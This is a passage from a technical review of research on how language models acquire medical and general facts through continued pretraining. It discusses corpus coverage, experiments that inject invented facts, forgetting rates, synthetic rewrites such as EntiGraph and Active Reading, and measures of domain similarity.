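To test how much the model depends on exact wording, they altered 2,000 passages from the training text and measured the loss on the altered versions. The loss on the original passages fell to 0.35, a probability of about 0.7 per token, so the model could nearly recite them. Replacing 8% of the tokens with synonyms in the same language raised the loss to 1.49, and replacing 8% of the words with a marker for unknown words raised it to 3.45. Rewriting the grammar of 40% of the sentences raised the loss less (to 1.29) than changing their vocabulary did (to 1.79).

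They also explain this way why the gains level off. Once the model has overfitted heavily, the losses for all four options rise, and the correct answer is no longer spared. A simpler possible cause is that the model has by then learned most of what it could from these abstracts.

Recitation is common in medical models. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that they reproduce more of their training text than their base models do. The reproduced passages included drug instructions and side effects, but also boilerplate such as a website's standard note on its sources.

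### Exercises mixed into the training text

The AdaXEval results overstate how much a model learns from raw text alone, because Zhao and colleagues also trained on exercises made from each abstract, such as completing it, reordering its shuffled sentences or condensing it into a title. They added up to five questions with answers that language models wrote about each abstract. Some of those questions probably cover the same facts as the test.

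The exercises must have made up a large part of the training text. The English abstracts average about eight sentences, so the 404,643 abstracts contain about 3.3 million. Even at 40 tokens per sentence, that is only about 130 million of the 500 million tokens. Many exercises repeat the abstract's text, so the model may have trained on a fact several times within one epoch, sometimes as a question, which would make the strong results on paraphrases less surprising.

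GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong options, while the correct option usually comes word for word from the training text. A model could therefore favour "fever and hepatosplenomegaly" merely because the phrase was in that text, without having learned that it answers the question. Scoring the four options without the question would show how much this affects the results.

Most importantly, the main runs had no control questions about facts that the corpus does not state. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with medical prose or from practice at answering questions, and either would also help with facts from other abstracts. The model improved by only three or four points in the other language, which suggests that these general skills account for little of the improvement. But training in one language can weaken a model in another, which would hide part of a general improvement.

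### Useful pages that never reach the corpus

Researchers can also study coverage by searching the training text for the answers to an existing test. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes such a search for a general model that the company trained from scratch. The researchers had noticed that a smaller model with web search did much better on short factual questions than a larger model without it. The facts were evidently online, so the larger model must have either failed to learn them or never trained on the pages containing them.

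They retrieved up to five useful web pages for each question in their factual benchmarks and looked for these pages in the training data.

| Where the useful pages were | Share |
|---|---|
| In the final corpus | 35% |
| Collected, but removed by a later filter | 24% |
| Never collected | 41% |

Adding the missing pages to the training text raised the scores, though Yandex does not report by how much. Yandex used these pages only for diagnosis and kept them out of later training to avoid selecting text to fit the test.

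The missing 65% is a share of pages, and other pages may state the same facts, so fact coverage was probably well above 35%. Even so, the result shows a risk of building a domain corpus with automatic filters. Yandex traced part of the loss to a small classifier that had rejected valuable pages, and replaced it with a sequence of filters that keeps about 95% of the relevant pages.

Yandex trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, changing only the data mixture. The improved mixture raised scores on a difficult factual benchmark from 51.2% to 56.1% and on expert medical questions from 55.3% to 59.2%. It included rewritten texts as well as more pages, so these gains do not isolate the effect of coverage.

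A smaller experiment held coverage constant by using only encyclopedia pages known to contain the answers to a test. The researchers did short runs of continued pretraining on these pages and varied the form in which they presented the material.

| Training text made from the same pages | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 59.5 |
| Questions and answers | 59.6 |
| Rewrites | 61.8 |
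| Original text and questions | 62.7 |
| Original text and rewrites | 64.1 |
| All three | 66.4 |

The corpus stated the tested facts in every case, yet the scores differed by seven points. Yandex gives no error margins, but the difference fits the sensitivity to wording that Zhao and colleagues observed. It also suggests that the exercises in Zhao and colleagues' training contributed to their gains. In medicine, too, training on rewritten articles gave substantially higher scores than training on the originals.

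When Yandex put the factual pages and their rewrites into a much larger corpus for longer training, the expected gains did not appear, and some long runs scored lower than the short ones. The company attributes this to dilution, since each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text. Training for more epochs did not solve the problem, but rewriting a much wider selection of factual pages helped.

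### Clinical abbreviations in web text and hospital notes

Medical abbreviations are convenient for this kind of research because they are easy to search for. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested whether models could expand abbreviations such as "PRN" (as needed), and estimated how often each one appears in large web collections. For each abbreviation, they counted the documents that also contain its expansion, then had GPT-4o read up to 500 of them to see what share used the intended meaning, since "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California.

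On 147 pairs of abbreviation and expansion, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model and the collection. Without the check by GPT-4o, it was 0.44 to 0.66. A model's accuracy was no more closely correlated with counts from its own training collection than with counts from others. LLaMA-7B's correlation was 0.56 with RedPajama, which stands in for its training data, and 0.64 with Dolma, which it was not trained on. The counts may therefore reflect how common a term is in general more than how often it appeared in a particular model's training data.

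Web text also differs greatly from hospital notes. Jia and colleagues built a second test, MedLingo, from 100 abbreviations in the discharge notes of MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in those notes, but it appears with its expansion in only about 12 documents in Dolma and in none in the two other collections. Of the models they tested on MedLingo, only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the AVSS question correctly.

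MedLingo also gives a natural comparison between medical models, because one of them, MeLLaMA, had trained on MIMIC notes as well as PubMed text.

| Medical model | Notes in its training text | Base model's accuracy | Medical model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLaMA-13B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Meditron-70B | No | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Undisclosed | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Undisclosed | 0.83 | 0.80 |

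MeLLaMA's 23-point lead is too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions. Its lead was largest on abbreviations that are common in notes but rare online, as expected if it had learned them from the notes. By contrast, PubMed-trained models had weak results on other clinical tasks, where the prompt contained most of the information needed. Meditron's eight-point lead could be chance. If it is real, articles also teach some abbreviations, and part of MeLLaMA's lead may have come from PubMed.

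Coverage of false claims may also teach models to endorse them, but the link between misinformation in training text and in models' answers remains unproven. Jia and colleagues asked models about 12 disputed medical claims and searched the web collections for documents that support or reject them. The two claims with the highest share of supporting documents were that fluoride causes cancer and that magnets relieve arthritis, and none of the three models with open training data denied either. Across all 12 claims, however, the models' tendency to endorse a claim had a correlation of only 0.28 with this share and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since a rank correlation across 12 claims has to reach about 0.59.

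### Rare facts and common facts

The idea that models know common facts better than rare ones comes from studies of general knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. People who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions about the rarest facts, so those questions were not simply harder.

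Such counts measure coverage only roughly. Kandpal and colleagues found that, in a sample of 300 documents mentioning both a question's subject and its answer, 33% contained enough information to answer the question. A model can also learn to associate two names without learning how they are related. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) estimated that BERT-type models' answers depend partly on how often two names occur together, regardless of what the text says about them.

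Recent work mostly confirms the connection. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicts recall at several points in the training of OLMo, an open general model. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) studied 38 models and found that model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the differences in how well 16 of them recalled scholarly references. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy also rises with the frequency of the particular name used in a question, which could matter for drugs, since they often have both a generic and a brand name.

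How often a fact appears in the training text only loosely predicts whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed models through pretraining and found that they learned some facts that came up fewer than ten times in a stretch of training and forgot some that came up more than a thousand times. *MemoReason* (2026) found no clear relationship between how often the names in a document occur in the training text and how much better a model does with real names than with invented ones (r = −0.10). But it counted each name separately, and Kandpal and colleagues had already found that such counts stop predicting accuracy for the rarest facts, where accuracy depends on whether the fact's two names occur together.

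### Adding and removing the documents

To show that stating a fact in the training text causes a model to learn it, researchers have to change the text, because correlations cannot establish cause. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web collection, then trained it again without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the trivia questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions about common facts but barely changed on rare ones, because it was already low there. Removing the documents also shortened the training by 30%, which weakens a model in general, and the comparison covers only questions whose documents were removed. However, the drop was large enough that shorter training is unlikely to explain all of it.

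This was pretraining from scratch. For continued pretraining, the closest thing to a control is a later experiment by Zhao and colleagues, designed to study transfer between languages. They trained the model for one epoch on English abstracts, either alone or with Japanese medical abstracts that excluded the source documents for the test questions. The table shows accuracy on the paraphrased Japanese questions, with the earlier four-epoch run for comparison.

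| Training text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.9 |
| English abstracts | 39.9 |
| English abstracts, and Japanese ones without the tested documents | 41.9 |
| Japanese abstracts with the tested documents, four epochs | 53.8 |

Adding Japanese medical text without the tested documents raised accuracy only two points more than the English abstracts alone, whereas training with those documents raised it by 19 points in total. The comparison is imperfect because the run in the fourth row covered 2 billion tokens and the run in the third covered 1 billion, and because the English abstracts stated many of the same facts. Still, if general training on Japanese medical text were the main cause of the gains, accuracy in the third row should be much closer to that in the fourth.

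Training on text that contains the tested facts does not help if the base model already knows them. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) continued pretraining a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters on Wikipedia, which contains the answers to many trivia questions. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, which the paper attributes to the model having already memorised much of Wikipedia. The AdaXEval corpus probably contained more new information, since the starting scores were low.

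Most of the gain on AdaXEval therefore very likely depends on the corpus stating the tested facts, but the evidence does not separate the effect of the abstracts from that of the exercises. Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment in which they write questions from 10,000 abstracts, leave a random half of the abstracts out of the training text, add no exercises, and compare the gains on the two halves. Experiments that insert invented facts come closer to this design, since no base model can have known those facts beforehand.

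## Experiments that insert new facts and count exposures

Researchers who invent the facts can decide when and how often the model trains on each one. They can then test recall after every step and link each change to a particular exposure.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo, whose developers publish saved copies from throughout pretraining and the exact training text. The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the Zorgon–Calidus government of Mars. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining on its usual text and added the passages to some of the batches. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in the same wording, and 40 appeared ten times in a new wording each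 time. Repeated exposures were 100 steps apart. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without the passages.

Each passage came with 15 cloze probes. Five repeated sentences from the passage exactly, five reworded those sentences, and five tested facts that could be inferred only by combining several sentences. The score was the log probability the model assigned to the correct answer. This measure can detect changes too small to alter what the model would write.

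### A jump at every exposure, then a decline

The probability of the correct answer rose within a few steps of each exposure and then fell again. If ℓ is the log probability of the answer, the gain from one exposure is

gain = ℓ(highest point in the next 50 steps) − ℓ(just before the exposure).

The peak comes slightly late because the training procedure spreads each batch's effect over several updates. Gains were largest on the exact sentences, smaller on the reworded ones and smallest on the probes that combine sentences. The first exposure produced the largest gain, and the later gains were roughly equal to one another.

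The 7-billion-weight model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-weight model, but copies of the same model saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about the same amount. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which could have hidden an improvement, but the result held when Chang and colleagues gave all three copies the same constant rate. Longer pretraining therefore doesn't seem to make a base model better at picking up facts. It helps mainly by providing more exposures.

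### How quickly the gains fade

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the total gain that remained t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)].

Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell along a nearly straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its gain between steps 1 and 10, another quarter between steps 10 and 100, and so on. Extending the line to R = 0 gives the point at which none of the gain is left. The table shows the estimates for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from the checkpoint saved at 500 billion tokens. The last column comes from a second run with batches one sixteenth the size.

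| Wording of the passages | Probe | a | Complete loss (billion tokens) | Complete loss, small batches (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same each time | Exact | 0.25 | 105 | 2.8 |
| Same each time | Reworded | 0.25 | 95 | 3.1 |
| Same each time | Combined | 0.20 | 209 | 3.0 |
| New each time | Exact | 0.21 | 234 | 2.8 |
| New each time | Reworded | 0.23 | 87 | 2.5 |
| New each time | Combined | 0.15 | 759 | 1.9 |

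Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn a fact that recurs at longer intervals than this, however long it trains, because it loses each gain before the next exposure. This would explain why models are poor at rare facts. It would also matter for domain corpora such as the German one, which has 9.5 billion tokens. A fact that appears there once doesn't recur until the next pass through the corpus, long after a model trained with small batches would have lost it completely.

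The threshold is much less certain than the fading. The runs stopped about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, but 87 billion tokens is about 21,000 steps, so the estimate extends the fitted line to roughly 14 times the range of the data. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but a true power law never reaches zero, so it would give no point of complete loss.

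The effect of batch size also looks larger in tokens than in steps. The small-batch run reaches complete loss after about 9,400 steps, a little under half as many as the larger-batch run. Most of the 35-fold difference in tokens arises because each small-batch step covers fewer tokens.

### A fact in twenty passages and a fact in none

Suppose one epoch of a domain corpus takes 2,000 steps, or about 8 billion tokens at OLMo's usual batch size. Twenty evenly spaced passages state fact A in varied wording, so the model trains on it every 100 steps, as in the experiment. No passage states fact B. At the start, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% when tested on either fact.

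The change in fact A's probability depends on how gains build up over many exposures. If each exposure leaves a lasting gain of 0.05 in log probability, twenty exposures add 1.0 and multiply the probability by 2.7, while eighty add 4.0 and multiply it by 55.

Another possibility is that each exposure adds 0.5 but the whole accumulated gain fades along the fitted line, starting afresh each time. With a = 0.23, the share left after 100 steps is 1 − 0.23 × 2 = 54%, so the gain after n exposures is

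Gₙ = 0.54 · Gₙ₋₁ + 0.5.

This levels off at 0.5/0.46 ≈ 1.09 after about eight exposures.

| | After one epoch | After four epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures to fact A | 20 | 80 |
| Probability of A if gains last | 2.7% | 55% |
| Probability of A if gains fade | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Exposures to fact B | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of B | 1% | 1% |

The sizes of the gains are invented, and only the rate of fading comes from the experiment. The two possibilities give almost the same result after one epoch but very different results after four. Chang and colleagues stopped at ten exposures, so their runs can't show which possibility is closer to the truth at eighty. If gains fade, more epochs don't help, but closer spacing helps a little. With 40 passages per epoch, fact A would reach 3.6%. Fact B gets no exposures no matter how many epochs the model trains for.

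### Facts that the new text leaves out

In practice, fact B would not stay at exactly 1%, because training on other facts changes the same weights. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied this with small models, most with 44 million weights, trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The tests used sentence templates that the model had never trained on for that person.

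The models first learned how common each answer was overall. They then stalled at the best score possible without information about individuals, and only later learned where each person was born. The length of the stall was nearly proportional to the number of people. Attention patterns determine which earlier words a model uses for its next prediction. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the stall disappeared. A model apparently has to learn to look up facts by name before it can store many of them. OLMo showed no such stall, presumably because even its earliest saved copy had already trained on about 170 billion tokens. Base models used for continued pretraining should be past this stage too.

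The stall was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, but the models were then slower to learn about people who appeared rarely. Training first on a subset of people and then on everyone worked better than any fixed mixture tested.

In an experiment closer to continued pretraining, Zucchet and colleagues took trained models and trained them further on biographies of new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the eventual loss of recall but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the models could probably still look facts up, but the further training had damaged the stored facts.

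When the models started to recall real answers, they also started to give confident wrong answers about people who appeared nowhere in their training text. Longer training could therefore make a model more confident in a wrong answer about fact B than it was before. The collapse is probably milder in large models, which have more room to store facts, and in text whose facts are less arbitrary than a random list of birthplaces.

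### Repeated and varied wording

Repeating a passage word for word gave larger gains per exposure than rewording it, even on the reworded probes. But the gains from repetition faded faster, and by 2,000 steps the two methods had reached similar levels. Rewording nearly closed the gap between results on exact and reworded probes, so the model's recall depended less on particular phrases.

Chang and colleagues also argue that varied wording slows forgetting, and that this explains why removing duplicate documents improves models. The evidence on reworded probes is mixed. For the 7-billion-weight model, varied wording lowered the forgetting rate a from 0.24 to 0.20 at the earliest stage but made no difference at the latest. For the smaller model at about 500 billion tokens, it raised a from 0.22 to 0.26.

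The wording of a fact affects what a model can do with it as well as how long the model retains it. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented countries, capital cities and the animals the cities are famous for, and wrote the facts in two forms. The narrative form states each fact directly in ten different templates, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The referencing form identifies the answer indirectly and never puts it next to the question. For example, it might say that Northbridge is red and Copperton is green, and then that the capital of Andoria is green.

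To find out what the models had learned, they compared the probability of the correct city in two ways:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | the same words)

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that knows the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. Models trained on the narrative form had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. They had learned that "Copperton" tends to follow "Andoria" and "capital", whether or not the sentence contained "not". Models trained on the referencing form had high ratios on both.

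The difference hardly showed in simple questions but was large elsewhere. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Test | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question (which city is famous for its lion?) | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Two facts combined | 38.8 | 92.5 |

A model can therefore score perfectly on direct questions and still do poorly on multiple choice, so relying on one test format can be misleading. The two kinds of learning also seem to occur in different parts of the network. When Zhang and colleagues restored the original weights layer by layer, restoring the lowest third removed the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, while restoring the middle layers removed most of the narrative model's ability to answer direct ones.

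They used this to improve training on ordinary narrative text. They trained the model, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original weights, and trained it again on the same text. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%. A second pass can evidently teach more than the first did, at least if something prevents the model from relying on the word associations it has already learned.

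The referencing form may have had an unfair advantage, because its passages require the model to link two statements and choose among several candidates, which is practice for the tests on which it did best. With real facts recently added to Wikipedia, its advantage on questions that combine facts was smaller: the model scored 74.6% after training on the referencing form and 61.3% after training on ordinary statements. It had scored 27.4% before training, so ordinary statements also taught it a good deal that it could use.

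### EntiGraph: many restatements of a small corpus

If varied wording helps, a researcher with a small corpus can generate more text that states its facts in different ways. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books, mostly fiction and journalism, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, prompts a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document. It then prompts the model to write about how two or three of them are related in that document, and repeats this for many combinations. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens this way, 350 times as many as in the originals.

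The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two epochs, mixed with general text to limit forgetting, and tested it on 4,609 four-option questions about the documents. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 19% to 42%. The model with no extra training scored 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant passages with each question, so training on the restatements produced 80% of the gain that search did.

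Training on the original documents alone lowered the model's score, even though Yang and colleagues tuned the number of epochs and the share of general text for this training. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general abilities. Ordinary paraphrases improved results more slowly than EntiGraph. The researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, so they did not test them at EntiGraph's full length.

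Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of EntiGraph text doubled. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of what the restatements add. A document may link A to B in one place and B to C in another without ever linking A to C. A generated text about A and C makes that link explicit. If t is the number of generated texts, the share of links that the model knows is roughly

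accuracy(t) ≈ p + C · [1 − Σ μₖ (1 − aₖ)ᵗ].

Here p is the share that the documents state directly, and C is the further share that a reader could work out from them. The remaining links fall into groups, where μₖ is the size of group k and aₖ is the chance that one more generated text covers a given link in it. The generated texts cover easy links before obscure ones, which produces a long, slow rise followed by a plateau.

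The curve fits the results closely, but it comes from a model in which one exposure teaches a link permanently. That contradicts what Chang and colleagues observed, so the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The explanation still points to a complication, because restatements that spell out implied links raise fact coverage as well as vary the wording, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

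Some of the gain might also have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained. Accuracy was lower at every training length but rose at the same rate, and after 334 million tokens it exceeded the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored without access to the documents. Most of the gain therefore came from the documents. EntiGraph also worked on transcripts of 15 technical lectures, though less well, raising accuracy from 48.3% to 53.9%.

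### Active Reading and comparisons at equal length

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of generating training text in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. In their own method, Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study a given document, such as making a timeline or explaining it by analogy, and then writes a text for each. They generated about 4 billion words with each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set for 20,000 steps. They tested the models on obscure facts from Wikipedia (SimpleWikiQA) and figures in company filings (the look-up questions in FinanceBench). The table gives accuracy in percent.

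| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, with the type of test described | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Since every run had the same number of steps, training length can't explain these differences. Fact coverage probably can't either. In a sample of 100 SimpleWikiQA questions, the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading did, but the model learned less from them. Active Reading's texts overlapped least with one another, and Lin and colleagues attribute its success to this variety. Active Reading text from a 70-billion-weight model produced a slightly lower score (62.3%) than text the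 8-billion-weight model wrote for itself.

Adding texts about other Wikipedia articles substantially lowered recall of the tested facts, much like the dilution that Yandex reported. Recall recovered when Lin and colleagues raised the learning rate thirtyfold and mixed in far more general text. They kept the number of steps on the tested documents at 5,000 but increased the total to 200,000, so those documents fell to 2.5% of the training text. The initial drop is consistent with forgetting between exposures, but the much wider spacing should then have made forgetting worse. Lin and colleagues have no firm explanation, and the result suggests that spacing alone doesn't determine whether a model retains a fact.

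They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating 1 trillion tokens, and trained on these for four epochs, mixed with an equal amount of general text. Accuracy on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, while a Llama model with 405 billion weights scored 17.1%. That is a large gain for a small model, but it required training on 8 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many as the Meditron corpus contains.

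### From invented facts to PubMed

The invented passages are unusually easy to learn from. Chang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to start and finish every sentence with a name, so the last few words usually contain the fact, and next-word prediction trains the model directly to get them right. A typical finding in an abstract, such as a modest reduction in symptoms among older patients with one form of a disease, is spread over a whole sentence, so each exposure may teach the model less.

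Models have also partly learned many medical facts before continued pretraining. If a model already gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, the answer's log probability can rise by at most 0.69, compared with 4.6 if it starts at 1%. The average gain should therefore be smaller on PubMed than on invented facts, as the modest results on medical exams suggest. But a partly learned fact may need only a few more exposures to become the model's most likely answer.

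Related facts make exposures hard to count. An abstract about treating heroin overdose with naloxone supports, but doesn't state, the claim that naloxone reverses fentanyl overdose, so a count of explicit statements would miss some useful training. Related facts can also interfere with each other, as when Bio-LM gave the same receptor for four different chemicals. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that related or conflicting facts could change how often a model needs to train on a fact, but their experiment doesn't test this. Their decay rates and thresholds are therefore poor guides to training on PubMed, though the pattern of small gains and gradual forgetting probably carries over.

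Hedged and negative findings may be the hardest for a model to learn. The abstract of a trial that found no benefit from a drug still names the drug and the disease in the same sentence. If a model learns mainly which words occur together, as the negation ratios suggest, training on that abstract could make it more likely to state that the drug works. A direct test would insert invented trial results, half of them negative, into the training text and check whether the model could tell the negative results from the positive ones.

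Generated restatements could help by expressing a negative result in many ways, but they can also introduce errors. Yang reports that about half of 150 sentences checked from the EntiGraph corpus were subjective, and that the source documents supported 94% of the rest. He warns that the generating model may hallucinate more when working from complex research papers. In medicine, omissions can also cause errors. A restatement that leaves out "in mice" turns a correct report into a false claim about patients, and a method that produces hundreds of variations could repeat that claim many times.

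## How similarity between bodies of text affects the gain

Developers who train on millions of PubMed articles don't know exactly what the articles state, unlike researchers who insert invented facts into their training text. Many developers therefore measure how similar the articles are to the test or to the base model's original training text. These measures take little compute and predict some gains fairly well, but they don't show whether the articles state a particular fact.

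### How researchers measure similarity

Vocabulary overlap is the simplest measure. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, listed the 10,000 most frequent words in each body of text, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". If V_A and V_B are two such lists of k words each,

overlap(A, B) = |V_A ∩ V_B| / k.

Here is an invented case with k = 8:

| Text | Most frequent words |
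|---|---|
| Exam questions | patient, pain, fever, blood, treatment, drug, infection, diagnosis |
| Journal abstracts | patients, treatment, study, risk, drug, infection, trial, results |
| Hospital notes | pt, pain, stable, blood, given, denies, fever, home |

The exam questions share three words with the abstracts (treatment, drug, infection) and three with the notes (pain, fever, blood), so the overlap is 3/8, or 38%, in both cases. "Patient", "patients" and "pt" count as three different words. By this measure, the notes are as similar to the exam as the abstracts are, although abstracts state general medical facts far more often.

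Two other measures use embeddings, which are vectors that a model computes for whole passages so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, sampled passages from an original training corpus C and a new domain D, and averaged the vectors of each to get μ_C and μ_D. In its simplest form, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the squared distance between the averages:

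MMD(C, D) = ‖μ_C − μ_D‖².

The Fréchet distance (FD) also compares how the vectors spread around their averages, which the covariance matrices Σ_C and Σ_D describe:

FD(C, D) = ‖μ_C − μ_D‖² + tr(Σ_C + Σ_D − 2(Σ_CΣ_D)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each passage had only one number instead of a vector, FD would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose a general web collection has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a narrow set of health articles has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The MMD is 0, so the two look identical, while the FD is 0.04.

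If someone swapped the drug names between abstracts so that each abstract named the wrong drug, the vocabulary overlap with any other text would stay the same, and the average embedding would probably change very little.

### Relevant and irrelevant text at equal length

A model might improve after continued pretraining only because it has trained for longer. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues trained separate copies of RoBERTa for 12,500 more steps on each of four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. They then fine-tuned the models on two classification tasks per domain, and compared the model trained on the relevant domain with one trained on a domain whose vocabulary was far from the task's. The scores are F1, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations.

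| Task | RoBERTa | Relevant text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 81.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 79.4 ± 1.3 (reviews) |
| Roles of sentences in trial abstracts (RCT) | 87.2 ± 0.1 | 87.6 ± 0.1 | 86.9 ± 0.1 (reviews) |
| Purpose of a citation (ACL-ARC) | 63.0 ± 5.8 | 75.4 ± 2.5 | 66.4 ± 4.1 (news) |
| Relations between computing terms (SciERC) | 77.3 ± 1.9 | 80.8 ± 1.5 | 79.2 ± 0.9 (news) |
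| Partisan news (HyperPartisan) | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 88.2 ± 5.9 | 76.4 ± 4.9 (computing) |
| News topics (AGNews) | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.2 (computing) |
| Helpful reviews (Helpfulness) | 65.1 ± 3.4 | 66.5 ± 1.4 | 65.1 ± 2.8 (biomedical) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 95.4 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.4 (biomedical) |

Irrelevant text left the model worse than no further training on five of the eight tasks and made no difference on a sixth. Training on news helped on the other two, both in computer science. These gains are weak evidence for Gururangan and colleagues' suggestion that any additional text may be useful in some cases, because both are within about one standard deviation of RoBERTa's score. One of the two tasks, on citations, also has only 139 test examples. The largest loss, ten points on the partisan news task, is just as uncertain because it amounts to about seven of the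 65 test articles.

The comparison is still good evidence that extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. On ChemProt, training on relevant text raised the score by 2.3 points, while training on irrelevant text for the same number of steps lowered it by 2.5. The control is slightly imprecise, because every run had 12,500 steps but the corpora range from 2.1 to 8.1 billion tokens. Gururangan and colleagues describe each run as a single pass over its corpus, and if that is exact, the number of tokens per step must have differed.

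Training text can also be partly relevant to a task. News and reviews share 40% of their frequent words, and a model trained on news scored 95.0 on film reviews, compared with 95.4 after training on reviews and 94.1 after training on biomedical papers.

A shared domain doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In another experiment, Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the unlabelled text of a single task, for 100 epochs. Training on ChemProt's text raised the model's ChemProt score to 82.6. Training instead on the text of RCT, which also consists of biomedical abstracts, resulted in a ChemProt score of 80.4, lower than that of RoBERTa without further training.

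"Don't Stop Pretraining" also added biomedical sentences to the ChemProt text, 50 for each sentence of the task. The model scored 83.3 with the most similar sentences available and 81.9 with random ones. Both sets were about the same size, so similarity probably accounts for most of the difference.

None of these tasks tests recall of facts. In ChemProt, the model classifies the relation between a chemical and a protein in a given sentence, after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled examples. Continued pretraining can improve this classification by adapting the model to the prose of biochemistry, without teaching it what any particular chemical does.

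### Text that resembles the original training text

Gururangan and colleagues' measurements before fine-tuning show an effect of similarity between the domain text and the model's original training text. After continued pretraining, RoBERTa's loss on unseen text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 for biomedical papers, from 1.63 to 1.34 for computer science and from 2.10 to 1.93 for reviews. It rose from 1.08 to 1.16 for news, which was already part of RoBERTa's original training text.

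Öncel and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern. They took domains from M2D2, a collection of Wikipedia articles and scientific papers sorted by subject, and trained five general models on each domain separately for one epoch. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, the 1-billion-weight OLMo and LLaMA-7B. Perplexity on unseen text from the same domain got worse for Wikipedia domains, such as agriculture and philosophy, and improved for scientific ones, such as nuclear physics and superconductivity. By both MMD and FD, the Wikipedia domains were closer to the models' original training text.

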